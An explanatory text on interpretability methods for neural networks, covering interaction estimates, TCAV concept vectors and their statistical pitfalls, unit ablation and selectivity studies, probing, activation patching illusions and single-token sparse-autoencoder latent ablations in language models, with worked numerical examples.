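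ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. It runs the model on randomly masked inputs, trains an ensemble of small decision trees to predict the model's scores, and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the accuracy of the trees' predictions. This works because interactions among many parts tend to come with interactions among subsets of those parts. When Butler and colleagues removed one part from a set with a large coefficient, the remaining set also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time, in both a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They found these coefficients with SPEX, so the check could have missed interactions that SPEX doesn't detect.

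*TT-FSI* (2026) addresses a separate problem, the amount of arithmetic needed to turn scores into interactions. It uses the fact that the calculation can be done one part at a time, as in the example where part 2 added 4 or 1 to the score.

A Fourier coefficient can't simply take the place of I(S) in the sign test. In the example, each single part has a coefficient of −1.25 even though it raises the score, because of the sign convention in the formula. A Fourier coefficient also averages over inputs in which the other parts are sometimes visible and sometimes masked, while I(S) keeps them all masked. The two are linked by

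I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ_{T ⊇ S} F(T)

where the sum runs over all sets T that contain S. For the pair, this gives 4 × 0.75 = 3, as before. The factor in front means that the conversion magnifies any error in the coefficients, by 4 for a pair and by 1,024 for a set of ten. An experimenter could therefore use these methods to estimate the signs of small interactions in long inputs, but should be wary of the signs of large ones.

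SPEX and ProxySPEX explain one input at a time, so an experimenter still has to match parts across samples. Matching words by position doesn't work, because the fifth word of one review has no relation to the fifth word of another. An experimenter could instead match text by content, for example by collecting every review that contains "not" directly before "too" and counting how often that pair's interaction is positive and how often it is negative. A whole layer of activations may have no parts to match, so researchers instead test whether moving along a fixed direction changes the class score the same way on every sample.

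## How is consistency tested for a direction inside the network?

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a sign test for directions in activation space. TCAV measures how often a small step towards a concept, such as stripes, raises the score for a class, such as "zebra".

### From example images to a score

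The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. They need not come from the network's training data.
2. Choose a layer, record its activations for both sets and fit a linear classifier that separates them. The CAV, v, is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. It points towards the concept examples and has length 1.
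3. For each image x of the class, calculate the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v. Here f(x) is the layer's activation vector, h is the function that the rest of the network applies to it to produce the class logit, and ∇h is the gradient of h. S(x) is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along v.
4. Divide the number of images with S(x) > 0 by the total number of images in the class. The result is the TCAV score.

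Suppose the layer has two units and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). For a zebra image with gradient (2, −1), the derivative S is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, which is positive. For another with gradient (1, −1), S is −0.2, which is negative. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.90.

Sign consistency is the share of derivatives that have the more common sign. If 90 of 100 derivatives are positive and the other ten are negative, the TCAV score and sign consistency are both 0.90. If eight are positive and 92 are negative, the TCAV score is 0.08 but sign consistency is 0.92, because the concept almost always counts against the class. Sign consistency is lowest at a TCAV score of 0.5, when half the derivatives are positive and half are negative.

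A score near 0 can also mean that the derivatives are zero rather than negative, because TCAV counts only the positive ones. In the toy classifier of the first section, the derivative along the unused feature b is zero on every sample, so b has a TCAV score of 0, the same as a feature that always lowers the class score. Reporting the shares of positive, negative and zero derivatives separately distinguishes the two cases.

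A TCAV score of 0.90, like sign consistency, does not measure the size of the effects. Kim and colleagues note that an experimenter could instead use a measure that includes magnitude.

Near the output, even a meaningless direction may get a perfect TCAV score. If only a linear layer separates the chosen layer from the logit, the gradient is the same for every image. The derivative along the direction is then also the same for every image, so the score must be 0 or 1.

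### A small step compared with full removal

A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but removing a concept can change the activations by a large amount, so the two can disagree when the rest of the network is not linear. In the table, z is the amount of a concept in the activations, and h(z) is the class score.

| Class score h(z) | Current z | Derivative | Change in score when z is set to 0 |
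|---|---|---|---|
| z² − z | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| min(z, 1) | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 4z − z² | 3 | −2 | −3 |

In the first row, adding a little more of the concept would raise the score, but removing it has no effect. In the second row, the score has reached its ceiling, so the derivative is zero even though removing the concept lowers the score. In the third row, adding more of the concept would lower the score, but so would removing it.

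A positive derivative also doesn't guarantee that a feature affects the network's answer. The derivative of the toy classifier's score with respect to a is 1 on every sample, but removing a changes none of its answers. TCAV has the advantage of needing no replacement value or partly masked inputs, but testing whether the answer depends on the concept requires larger interventions.

### Comparing a concept with random directions

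Any two sets of images, even random ones, can produce a CAV, and a random CAV can get a high TCAV score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore refitted each CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. They used a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, an image network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras at one layer but failed the test.

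The value 0.5 follows from symmetry. If both sets are random, swapping them reverses the CAV, so a score of 0.7 becomes 0.3. Over many random pairs, the average is 0.5 if no derivative is exactly zero. If 20% of the derivatives are zero, the average is 0.4. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) avoids this assumption by fitting CAVs to random images in place of concept examples and using their average score as the baseline.

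Suppose 30 refits give an average score of 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is 0.20/√30 = 0.037, so the average is 3.3 standard errors above 0.5, and the p-value is about 0.003. This is convincing for a single test. But an experimenter who tries 20 concepts at five layers runs 100 tests and needs a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/100 = 0.0005, and the result is no longer significant. Kim and colleagues divided their threshold by 2, which would be too lenient for a search of this size.

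With enough refits, even a negligible effect becomes statistically significant. If 500 refits had the same standard deviation, an average of 0.53 would give a p-value of about 0.001. The refits also reuse the same concept images. A low p-value therefore shows that the result holds when the random images change, but the result might differ with another person's photographs of stripes.

### Captions written into images

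Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they could estimate the right answer independently. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a one-word caption at the bottom of each. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the class. In others, a random word replaced the class name with a set probability, such as 30%. They trained four networks, each with a different replacement probability, so each could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both.

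The researchers measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to see whether it could recognise the class from the picture alone. Low accuracy meant that it had relied on the caption. They then fitted one CAV to the pictures and another to captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture's TCAV score was high in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the picture's TCAV score both increased as the captions became less reliable. By comparison, 50 people used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

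The experiment supports TCAV in a favourable case, where the pictures and captions were easy to separate. The independent answer is also only approximate, because a network that classifies well without captions may still use them when they are present.

A concept that supports one class may support another just as much. Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm more common at grade 2 had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

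### Different layers, different answers

Each CAV belongs to one layer, so a TCAV score describes the network's response to a change at that layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding one at an earlier layer has exactly the same effect as adding the other at a later layer. If g maps the earlier activations a to the later ones, this requires

g(a + v₁) = g(a) + v₂

for every input. A common operation in neural networks, g(a) = max(0, a), shows why this is difficult. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing. No single v₂ can match both results. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for smooth functions, exact consistency requires g to be the sum of a linear function and a periodic one that repeats after each step of v₁, which is unlikely in a trained network.

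One test of consistency compared concept activation vectors (CAVs) for stripes from neighbouring layers of ResNet-50. The CAVs matched each other better than random vectors did, but not exactly. Directly optimising the later layer's vector to match the earlier one reduced the mismatch but didn't eliminate it.

TCAV scores can contradict each other even when every CAV separates its examples well. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a dataset of synthetic images containing coloured and textured shapes, and trained a network to recognise solid red squares, among other classes. CAVs for shapes were over 93% accurate at every layer. Yet the TCAV score for "cross" suggested that crosses supported the class at one layer and opposed it at the next.

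Their layer consistency score is |2p − 1|, where p is the share of layers at which a concept's score was above the random baseline. With four layers, a 4–0 split gives 1, a 3–1 split gives 0.5 and a 2–2 split gives 0.

| Networks and concepts | Average layer consistency | Share at or below 0.5 | Share at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | 0.841 | 23% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50, 6 classes and 16 concepts | 0.868 | 14% | 2.1% |

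The averages mean that about 92% and 93% of layers agreed with the majority. Random signs would give an average consistency of only 0.375 with four layers, so the agreement is substantial. But at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest for roughly one class–concept pair in seven in ResNet-50 and nearly one in four in Elements, and testing only one layer would not reveal this disagreement.

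Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. They suggest that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, in which case disagreement between layers may reflect a real difference within the network rather than measurement error. *E-TCAV* (2026) also reports disagreement between layers, but proposes using the second-to-last layer as a substitute for the others because it takes less computation. In networks that end with one linear layer, every TCAV score computed from a single CAV at that second-to-last layer is 0 or 1, so these scores cannot show whether a concept's effect varies between images.

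### Concepts that come mixed together

A CAV is named after its examples, but it may point towards anything those examples share. In the toy classifier, a, a′ and b all equal the label. If an experimenter collected samples with b = 1 and samples with b = 0, the average difference between them would be the same for a, a′ and b, so the resulting CAV would point equally along all three. The derivative along it would be positive on every sample, and the test would credit b with the effects of a and a′. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), CAV scores and ordinary probes both tend to absorb the contribution of correlated concepts.

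Nicolson and colleagues reproduced the problem with three versions of the Elements dataset. When every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively associated. When only triangles could be red, the two CAVs were slightly similar. When red and triangles always occurred together, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

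In the second version, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though colour was not part of the definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use red and that the TCAV score was misleading. However, perfect accuracy shows only that the network didn't need red. Every red shape in that dataset was a triangle, so red was evidence for "triangle", and the network could have used it to raise a class score that was already high enough.

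A CAV also depends on the negative examples used to fit it. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and fitted CAVs for signs that doctors look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. With random images as negatives, the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate. With images labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but CAVs for opposite signs often became more similar to each other than to any other CAV, probably because they shared negatives.

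Nicolson and colleagues decided that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, even though many of the scores agreed across layers and the irregular signs supported a diagnosis of cancer, as a doctor would expect. A consistent score is only useful if the direction represents the concept it is named after.

A CAV can also encode position, because in a convolutional layer it has a separate weight for each channel at each place in the grid. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise striped triangles on the left of an image. CAVs fitted to stripes on the left had high TCAV scores for this class, while those fitted to stripes on the right often did no better than the random baseline. This was correct because the class depended on position.

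A CAV can also depend on position by accident. In the skin images, the CAV for dark borders had its largest weights along the top edge. Randomly flipping the example images made the CAV more accurate but did little to even out the weights. Nicolson and colleagues recommend mapping the length of the CAV at each grid position before interpreting its score.

### More random images do not always steady the score

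The random images used to fit a CAV are another source of variation. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved under mild assumptions that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They found roughly the same pattern in experiments with images, tables, text and image–text models.

In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew, even though the CAV became more stable. They attribute this largely to borderline images, whose derivatives are close to zero. The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, and a tiny change in the CAV can flip that sign when the derivative is close to zero.

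Suppose 60 of 100 images have clearly positive derivatives and the other 40 have a true derivative of zero. If an error in the CAV shifts all 40 in the same direction, the score jumps between 0.60 and 1.00 from one fit to the next. Adding random images shrinks the error, but even a tiny error makes those 40 derivatives positive or negative, so the score still jumps. If the true derivatives are small but not zero, more data eventually helps, though the amount needed may be impractical.

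Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images into s separate sets, fitting a CAV to each and averaging the TCAV scores. The variance of the average is proportional to 1/s. If a single score has a standard deviation of 0.20, the average of 25 has a standard deviation of 0.04. When the direction needs to be stable rather than the score, they recommend fitting one CAV with all the random images.

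In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute the advice to split the images. Smaller sets produce noisier CAVs, which push the average score towards 0.5. Suppose that, over repeated fits to all the examples, an image's derivative averages two standard deviations above zero. It is then positive in about 98% of fits. If the experimenter splits the examples into five sets, each CAV has five times the variance, and the derivative is positive in only 81% of fits. Averaging the scores from the five sets gives a steadier result, but one that understates how reliable the sign is.

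Their alternative fits one CAV to all the examples and replaces each yes-or-no vote with a gradual one. If S is an image's derivative and τ is the standard deviation caused by noise in the CAV, the vote is

Φ(κS/τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and κ controls how sharply the vote changes around zero. With κ = 1, a derivative of zero contributes 0.50, one standard deviation above zero contributes 0.84, and two contribute 0.98. Under their assumptions, the vote is then the probability that the true derivative is positive. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the expected result matches the average of s separate fits, but its variance is about a third lower.

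Schnoor and colleagues compared the methods on bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten classes and 250 refits per setting. The standard score varied most, and the version with the smaller κ varied least. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the main benefit was a better estimate of uncertainty.

Gradual votes don't correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction. In the bird images Schnoor and colleagues used, some attributes were more common in certain species, so the difference between images with and without an attribute partly reflected the species. When they compared birds within each species instead, the share of positive derivatives sometimes changed considerably. Gradual votes also don't measure the size of an effect. A derivative of 0.001 still gets a vote close to 1 if the noise is only 0.0001.

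### Directions bent by noise

The direction that best separates two sets of examples can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Let t be +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and let n be unrelated noise. Suppose one unit has the value t + n and another has the value n. Subtracting the second from the first recovers t, so a good linear classifier uses the direction (1, −1). But adding the concept changes only the first unit, so the concept's direction is (1, 0).

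If the class score is the first unit plus twice the second, its derivative is +1 along the true direction, (1, 0). Along the classifier's direction, (1, −1), it is 1 − 2 = −1 before rescaling the vector to length 1. The TCAV score would be 1 for the true direction and 0 for the classifier's, and refitting the classifier with more data would make the wrong score more consistent without correcting it.

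*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposes a pattern-based CAV to address this. For a concept that is either present or absent, this CAV is the average activation vector of the concept examples minus that of the other examples. In the example above, the noise averages out and the difference points along (1, 0). Wenkmann and Garreau also favour this difference of means because it is fast to compute and gave the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computing time.

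To test whether pattern-based CAVs improve TCAV, Pahde and colleagues used FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset in which they defined each of ten classes by one body part, such as the beak or wings, and varied the other parts at random. An accurate network must use the defining part, so they expected TCAV scores far from 0.5. They measured the distance from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs reached this maximum in all three networks tested, while CAVs from linear classifiers reached it in ResNet18 but not in VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0.

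Distance from 0.5 is an incomplete check because a TCAV score of 0 would count as perfect even if the part supported the class. Pahde and colleagues also compared CAVs with how activations changed when they added or removed a concept. Across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and three datasets with controlled concepts, the pattern-based CAVs matched that change more closely, while the classifier-based ones better separated images with and without the concept.

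The difference of means is still used, for example in *ConEx* (2026), which takes its negative examples from image regions that show other concepts. Taking the difference of means removes noise unrelated to the concept but keeps anything that differs on average between the two sets. If most of the striped examples are also outdoor photographs and the random ones are not, the CAV will point partly towards "outdoors", however many images the experimenter collects.

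## Does the network's decision depend on the feature?

A positive derivative shows that a small increase in a feature would raise the class score, but the network's answers may not depend on that feature. To test for dependence, an experimenter removes or changes the feature and counts how many answers change. The count can vary a lot depending on which value replaces the feature, how many features are removed together and which classes are included.

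### What to put in the feature's place

Ablation usually fixes a feature at zero or at its mean. An experimenter can also resample the feature by replacing its value with the one from another randomly chosen input. The feature then keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries information about the current input.

These choices can lead to three different conclusions about the same unit. Suppose a unit z is 6 when y = 1 and 4 when y = 0. Another unit, e, is 0.5 when y = 1 and −0.5 when y = 0. The network computes z + e − 5 and outputs 1 when the result is above zero.

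| Replacement for z | Score when y = 1 | Score when y = 0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | −1.5 | 100% |
| Zero | −4.5 | −5.5 | 50% |
| Mean (5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 100% |
| Value from another sample (6 or 4) | 1.5 or −0.5 | 0.5 or −1.5 | 75% |

The unit never takes the value zero, so zero ablation pushes every score far below the threshold. Most of that effect comes from removing a constant offset rather than information about y. Mean ablation keeps the offset, and e alone is then enough to classify every sample correctly. Resampling gives z a wrong value half the time, and e is too weak to correct it. So the network can classify the samples without information from z, but z determines the result whenever z and e indicate different classes.

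In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that fixing units at their mean did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They therefore used zero in their other experiments. The mean probably did more damage because many units in such networks are inactive on most images, so zero is a more typical value for them.

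### Selective units and the accuracy of single classes

Early studies of image classifiers asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. Morcos and colleagues measured a unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. In convolutional networks, a "unit" here means a whole channel, at every position in the image.

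Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting increase in test loss, a measure of error that also reflects the network's confidence. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 that classified photographs from ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. The researchers concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance and that selectivity might even be harmful.

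However, the loss was averaged over all classes, which can hide severe damage to one of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy class by class. One of their networks, an AlexNet, sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points.

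Zhou and colleagues removed units from the last convolutional layer one at a time. For more than half of them, this lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but overall accuracy never fell by as much as one point. Looking only at the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage, because each class had only 200 test images and some class will do badly by chance. But removing random directions in activation space, which is subject to the same bias, lowered accuracy on the worst-hit classes by less.

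Removing selective units did more damage to the worst-hit class, but selectivity still failed to identify the units that mattered most to overall performance. The two studies therefore agree on how removal affects overall performance but disagree on whether that is the right measure of a unit's importance.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended the test to groups of units in a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each class, they used training images to rank the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. They then used separate images to measure the effect of removing groups of units, which keeps units that looked important by chance from inflating the measured effect. The table shows the results for ski resorts. The middle column gives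 the accuracy of telling ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two categories weighted equally.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Removing 20 units almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, and keeping only those 20 preserved most of it. As a group, they were necessary and nearly sufficient for this class within this layer. The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, so none simply detected ski resorts. Across all 365 classes, removing the top 20 units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, but removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

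These groups must overlap, because choosing 20 units for each of 365 classes makes 7,300 selections from 512 units, or about 14 classes per unit on average. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best matched a recognisable concept tended to be important to many classes. For example, a unit that responds to snow can help identify a ski resort without being specific to ski resorts.

Removing features can also improve accuracy on some classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed 10% or 25% of the channels from individual layers of VGG-19. The damage varied by class, and the network recognised some classes more accurately. This can happen when a unit raises the score of a competing class. If a unit that responds to snow sometimes makes the network mistake a glacier for a ski resort, removing it will correct those mistakes while causing others.

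### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation tests a network that has already been trained with the feature present. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that ablation therefore can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units at all.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing the training objective. Their networks minimised

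classification loss − α × average selectivity

so a negative α discouraged selective units and a positive α encouraged them. They trained 20 networks for each setting. In ResNet18, trained on the small photographs of Tiny ImageNet, α = −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in ordinary training. Reducing selectivity below about 0.10 increasingly harmed accuracy.

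Encouraging selectivity was worse for accuracy, which fell at even the smallest positive α that Leavitt and Morcos tried and dropped to about 25% at α = 5. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, by contrast, they could lower average selectivity almost to zero while reducing accuracy by only about two percentage points.

Training under this penalty could move class information from single units to directions that combine many units. The researchers checked for this by searching each layer for the combinations with the highest possible selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty increased, so the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations of units. But in the last two convolutional layers, the maximum stayed about the same, so highly selective directions could still exist close to the output.

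The results therefore show that a network can classify well with few selective units. They don't contradict the ablation results for ski resorts, because one network can rely on selective units that a differently trained network would never develop.

### Information that the network does not need

A class or property can be decodable without being used, as feature b in the toy classifier showed. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this in trained networks by making a property useless for the networks' task. The networks had to decide whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

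From 392,702 training pairs, the researchers selected 69,652 in which the main verb of both sentences was in the past tense. Tense was the same in every example, so it could not help a network choose between the three answers. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of pairs without this restriction. They then used probes to predict the tense of new sentences, some past and some present, from the networks' internal sentence vectors. They repeated the procedure with sentences whose subjects were all singular, and again with sentences whose objects were all singular.

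The table gives probe accuracy for a network that averages its activations over the words of a sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probes did almost as well when the property had been useless during training. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started such a network with random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, so the network retained some information about tense even without the pretrained vectors.

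A high probe score is thus poor evidence that the task required the property. But the experiment didn't test whether changing a sentence's tense would change the networks' answers. A network that had seen only past-tense sentences might respond oddly to present-tense sentences.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests more directly whether a model uses a property, by removing the property from the model's activations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. For example, an experimenter can remove part-of-speech information from the activations of the language model BERT and pass the edited activations to the layer that predicts words. If the predictions barely change, the model probably made little use of that information. The study found that a high probe score did not mean that the model used the property to predict words.

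One way to remove a property is to subtract the part of an activation vector h that lies along a probe's direction v, where v has length 1:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

With h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2, so subtracting 2v from h gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The edited vector has no component along v, but a new probe may find the same property in another direction. The experimenter can remove that direction too, and repeat until linear probes do no better than guessing.

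Removing too many directions can damage unrelated information, so a change in behaviour does not prove that the model used the property. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage to expect from the editing itself. Linear editing can also leave nonlinear traces of the property, the same problem that prevented Lovering and Pavlick from settling whether their networks used a concept. A property that matters little for predicting words could still matter for a classifier built on the same model.

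### Features with backups

Ablation can also make an important feature look unimportant. In the toy classifier, removing *a* did not change any answers because *a′* carried the same information. Real networks can develop such backups during training, especially with dropout, which repeatedly switches off a random share of their units.

Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network trained with dropout needs only enough copies of a feature to withstand losing the share of units that dropout removes. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, using either correct or random labels, with dropout removing 10%, 20% or 30% of units. All the networks kept nearly all of their accuracy on the training data until the researchers removed about the same share of units as dropout had. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster, a difference that a test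 removing only a few units would have missed.

Dropout had a similar effect in the place classifier. When Zhou and colleagues added it to the last convolutional layer, removing single units from that layer reduced accuracy on individual classes much less, although adding dropout lowered the network's overall accuracy by only about 2%. The same unit-by-unit test could therefore find important units in one network and almost none in another that classifies nearly as well.

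The obvious remedy is to remove several features together, but there are too many combinations to test them all. A layer with 512 units has 130,816 pairs and about 22 million sets of three. Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search, which repeatedly removes whichever unit causes the largest further drop in a class's accuracy. Removing five units this way lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of units had a negligible effect.

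Removing units together can reverse a conclusion reached by removing them one at a time. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* describes a study in which Amjad and others got results consistent with those of Morcos and colleagues when they removed single units, but their results suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial when they removed many together.

A greedy search can still miss perfect backups. If removing either a or a′ alone changes no answers, the search won't prioritize either one. Measuring the class score may help, because removing a from the toy classifier lowers the score on some samples without changing the answer. But if a network computed max(a, a′) instead of a + a′, removing one would not change the score either. The experimenter would have to remove both, or remove everything else and check whether one of them is sufficient.

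### When patching opens an unused route

Activation patching avoids fixed replacement values by copying part of an activation vector from one input to another, but it can still create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov and others, 2023) argues that a patch can change the output through a route the model does not use, as in the three-coordinate example in the first section.

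The mathematics shows how this happens. Let A and B be the activation vectors for two inputs, and let v be a direction of length 1. Patching A's component along v into B gives

B + ((A − B) · v)v

If the output is w · h for an activation vector h, the patch changes B's output by ((A − B) · v) × (w · v). The first factor measures how much the inputs differ along v, and the second measures how strongly v affects the output. One component of v can produce the first factor while a different component produces the second.

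In the three-coordinate example, the difference between the inputs comes from the first coordinate and the effect on the output comes from the second. In the paper's terms, the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant.

Testing a larger subspace does not necessarily solve the problem. The paper argues that the same illusion can occur if the subspace also contains directions that hardly vary with the feature, and that a network with many dimensions probably has such directions. These extra directions add almost nothing to the patch, so the misleading route still determines its effect. But the effect disappears if the experimenter copies the disconnected and dormant coordinates separately, because the dormant one has the same value for both inputs.

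Wu and others disputed the argument in a 2024 reply. One difficulty in applying it is that a direction can have a disconnected component and still describe the network accurately. Suppose the output equals the second of two coordinates, and two inputs differ by (a, b). Their outputs then differ by b, while patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by (a + b)/2.

| Difference between inputs | Real contribution | Effect of the patch |
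|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1.5 |

The direction and the network are the same in every row. In the first row, the activations vary along the patched direction, so the patch gives the right answer even though the output doesn't depend on the first coordinate. In the second, the entire effect is an artefact, and in the third, the patch overstates a real contribution. Splitting a direction into connected and disconnected parts is therefore not enough to reject it. The experimenter also needs to know how the activations vary on real inputs and whether the patched values fall within the range seen on those inputs.

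### Removing the latent for a word

The most extensive of these necessity tests concerns next-word prediction, in which a language model assigns a logit to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied SAE latents that each correspond to one token, such as "Manhattan", because their meaning is easier to check than that of a latent for an abstract concept.

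For their ablation experiments, the researchers selected latents whose output direction closely matched the model's vector for one token. They ran the models on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens. Wherever a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution from the model's activations and measured the change in the logit for its token. Subtracting only this contribution avoids the SAE's reconstruction error.

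As controls, the researchers removed other latents with a similar average activation from the same SAE. A layer passed if removing single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls, after correction for multiple tests. Of the 208 layers tested, 178 passed. The researchers also read a ranking of possible tokens directly from the same layer. The last column of the table gives the share of latents whose removal left the token's rank at no more than twice its original value.

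| Model | SAE family | Layers that passed | Median change in logit | Rank preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
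| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

Most of the median effects are tiny. If the other logits stay the same, lowering a token's logit by 0.0024 reduces its odds by about 0.24%. The median effect in Llama-3.1-8B would reduce them by about 31%. The averages are larger than the medians because some latents matter much more than others. Removing a latent for a number changed the logit by more than 0.1 in 58% of cases, compared with 13% for nouns.

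A lower logit also doesn't mean that the model predicts the text less accurately. When a latent is active because the current word is "Manhattan", the next word is usually something else, so lowering the logit for "Manhattan" may not reduce accuracy. The study shows that the latents influence this logit, but does not test whether they are necessary for correct predictions.

The selection method could have produced some of this influence. If a latent's direction resembles the direction that raises a token's logit, subtracting it will tend to lower that logit regardless of what the latent normally does. Cho and colleagues therefore compared the single-token latents with control latents whose directions were as close as possible to the same token vectors. The single-token latents still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers they checked. But close matches were rare. In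 layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the controls lowered the logit by 1.318 on average, compared with 1.908 for the single-token latents, so direction alone may explain much of the effect there.

The effect of depth varied between models, so the study's conclusion that later latents affect the output more does not hold for all of them. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the average drop in the logit rose from 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.262 in the last quarter, and the drop also grew with depth in the other Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it peaked at 1.828 in layer 1 and was only 0.276 in layer 29.

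In the smaller Gemma models, removing early latents caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in subsequent layers as removing late ones, partly because an early layer has more layers after it. Still, an early latent with little effect on the final logit may influence what later layers compute.

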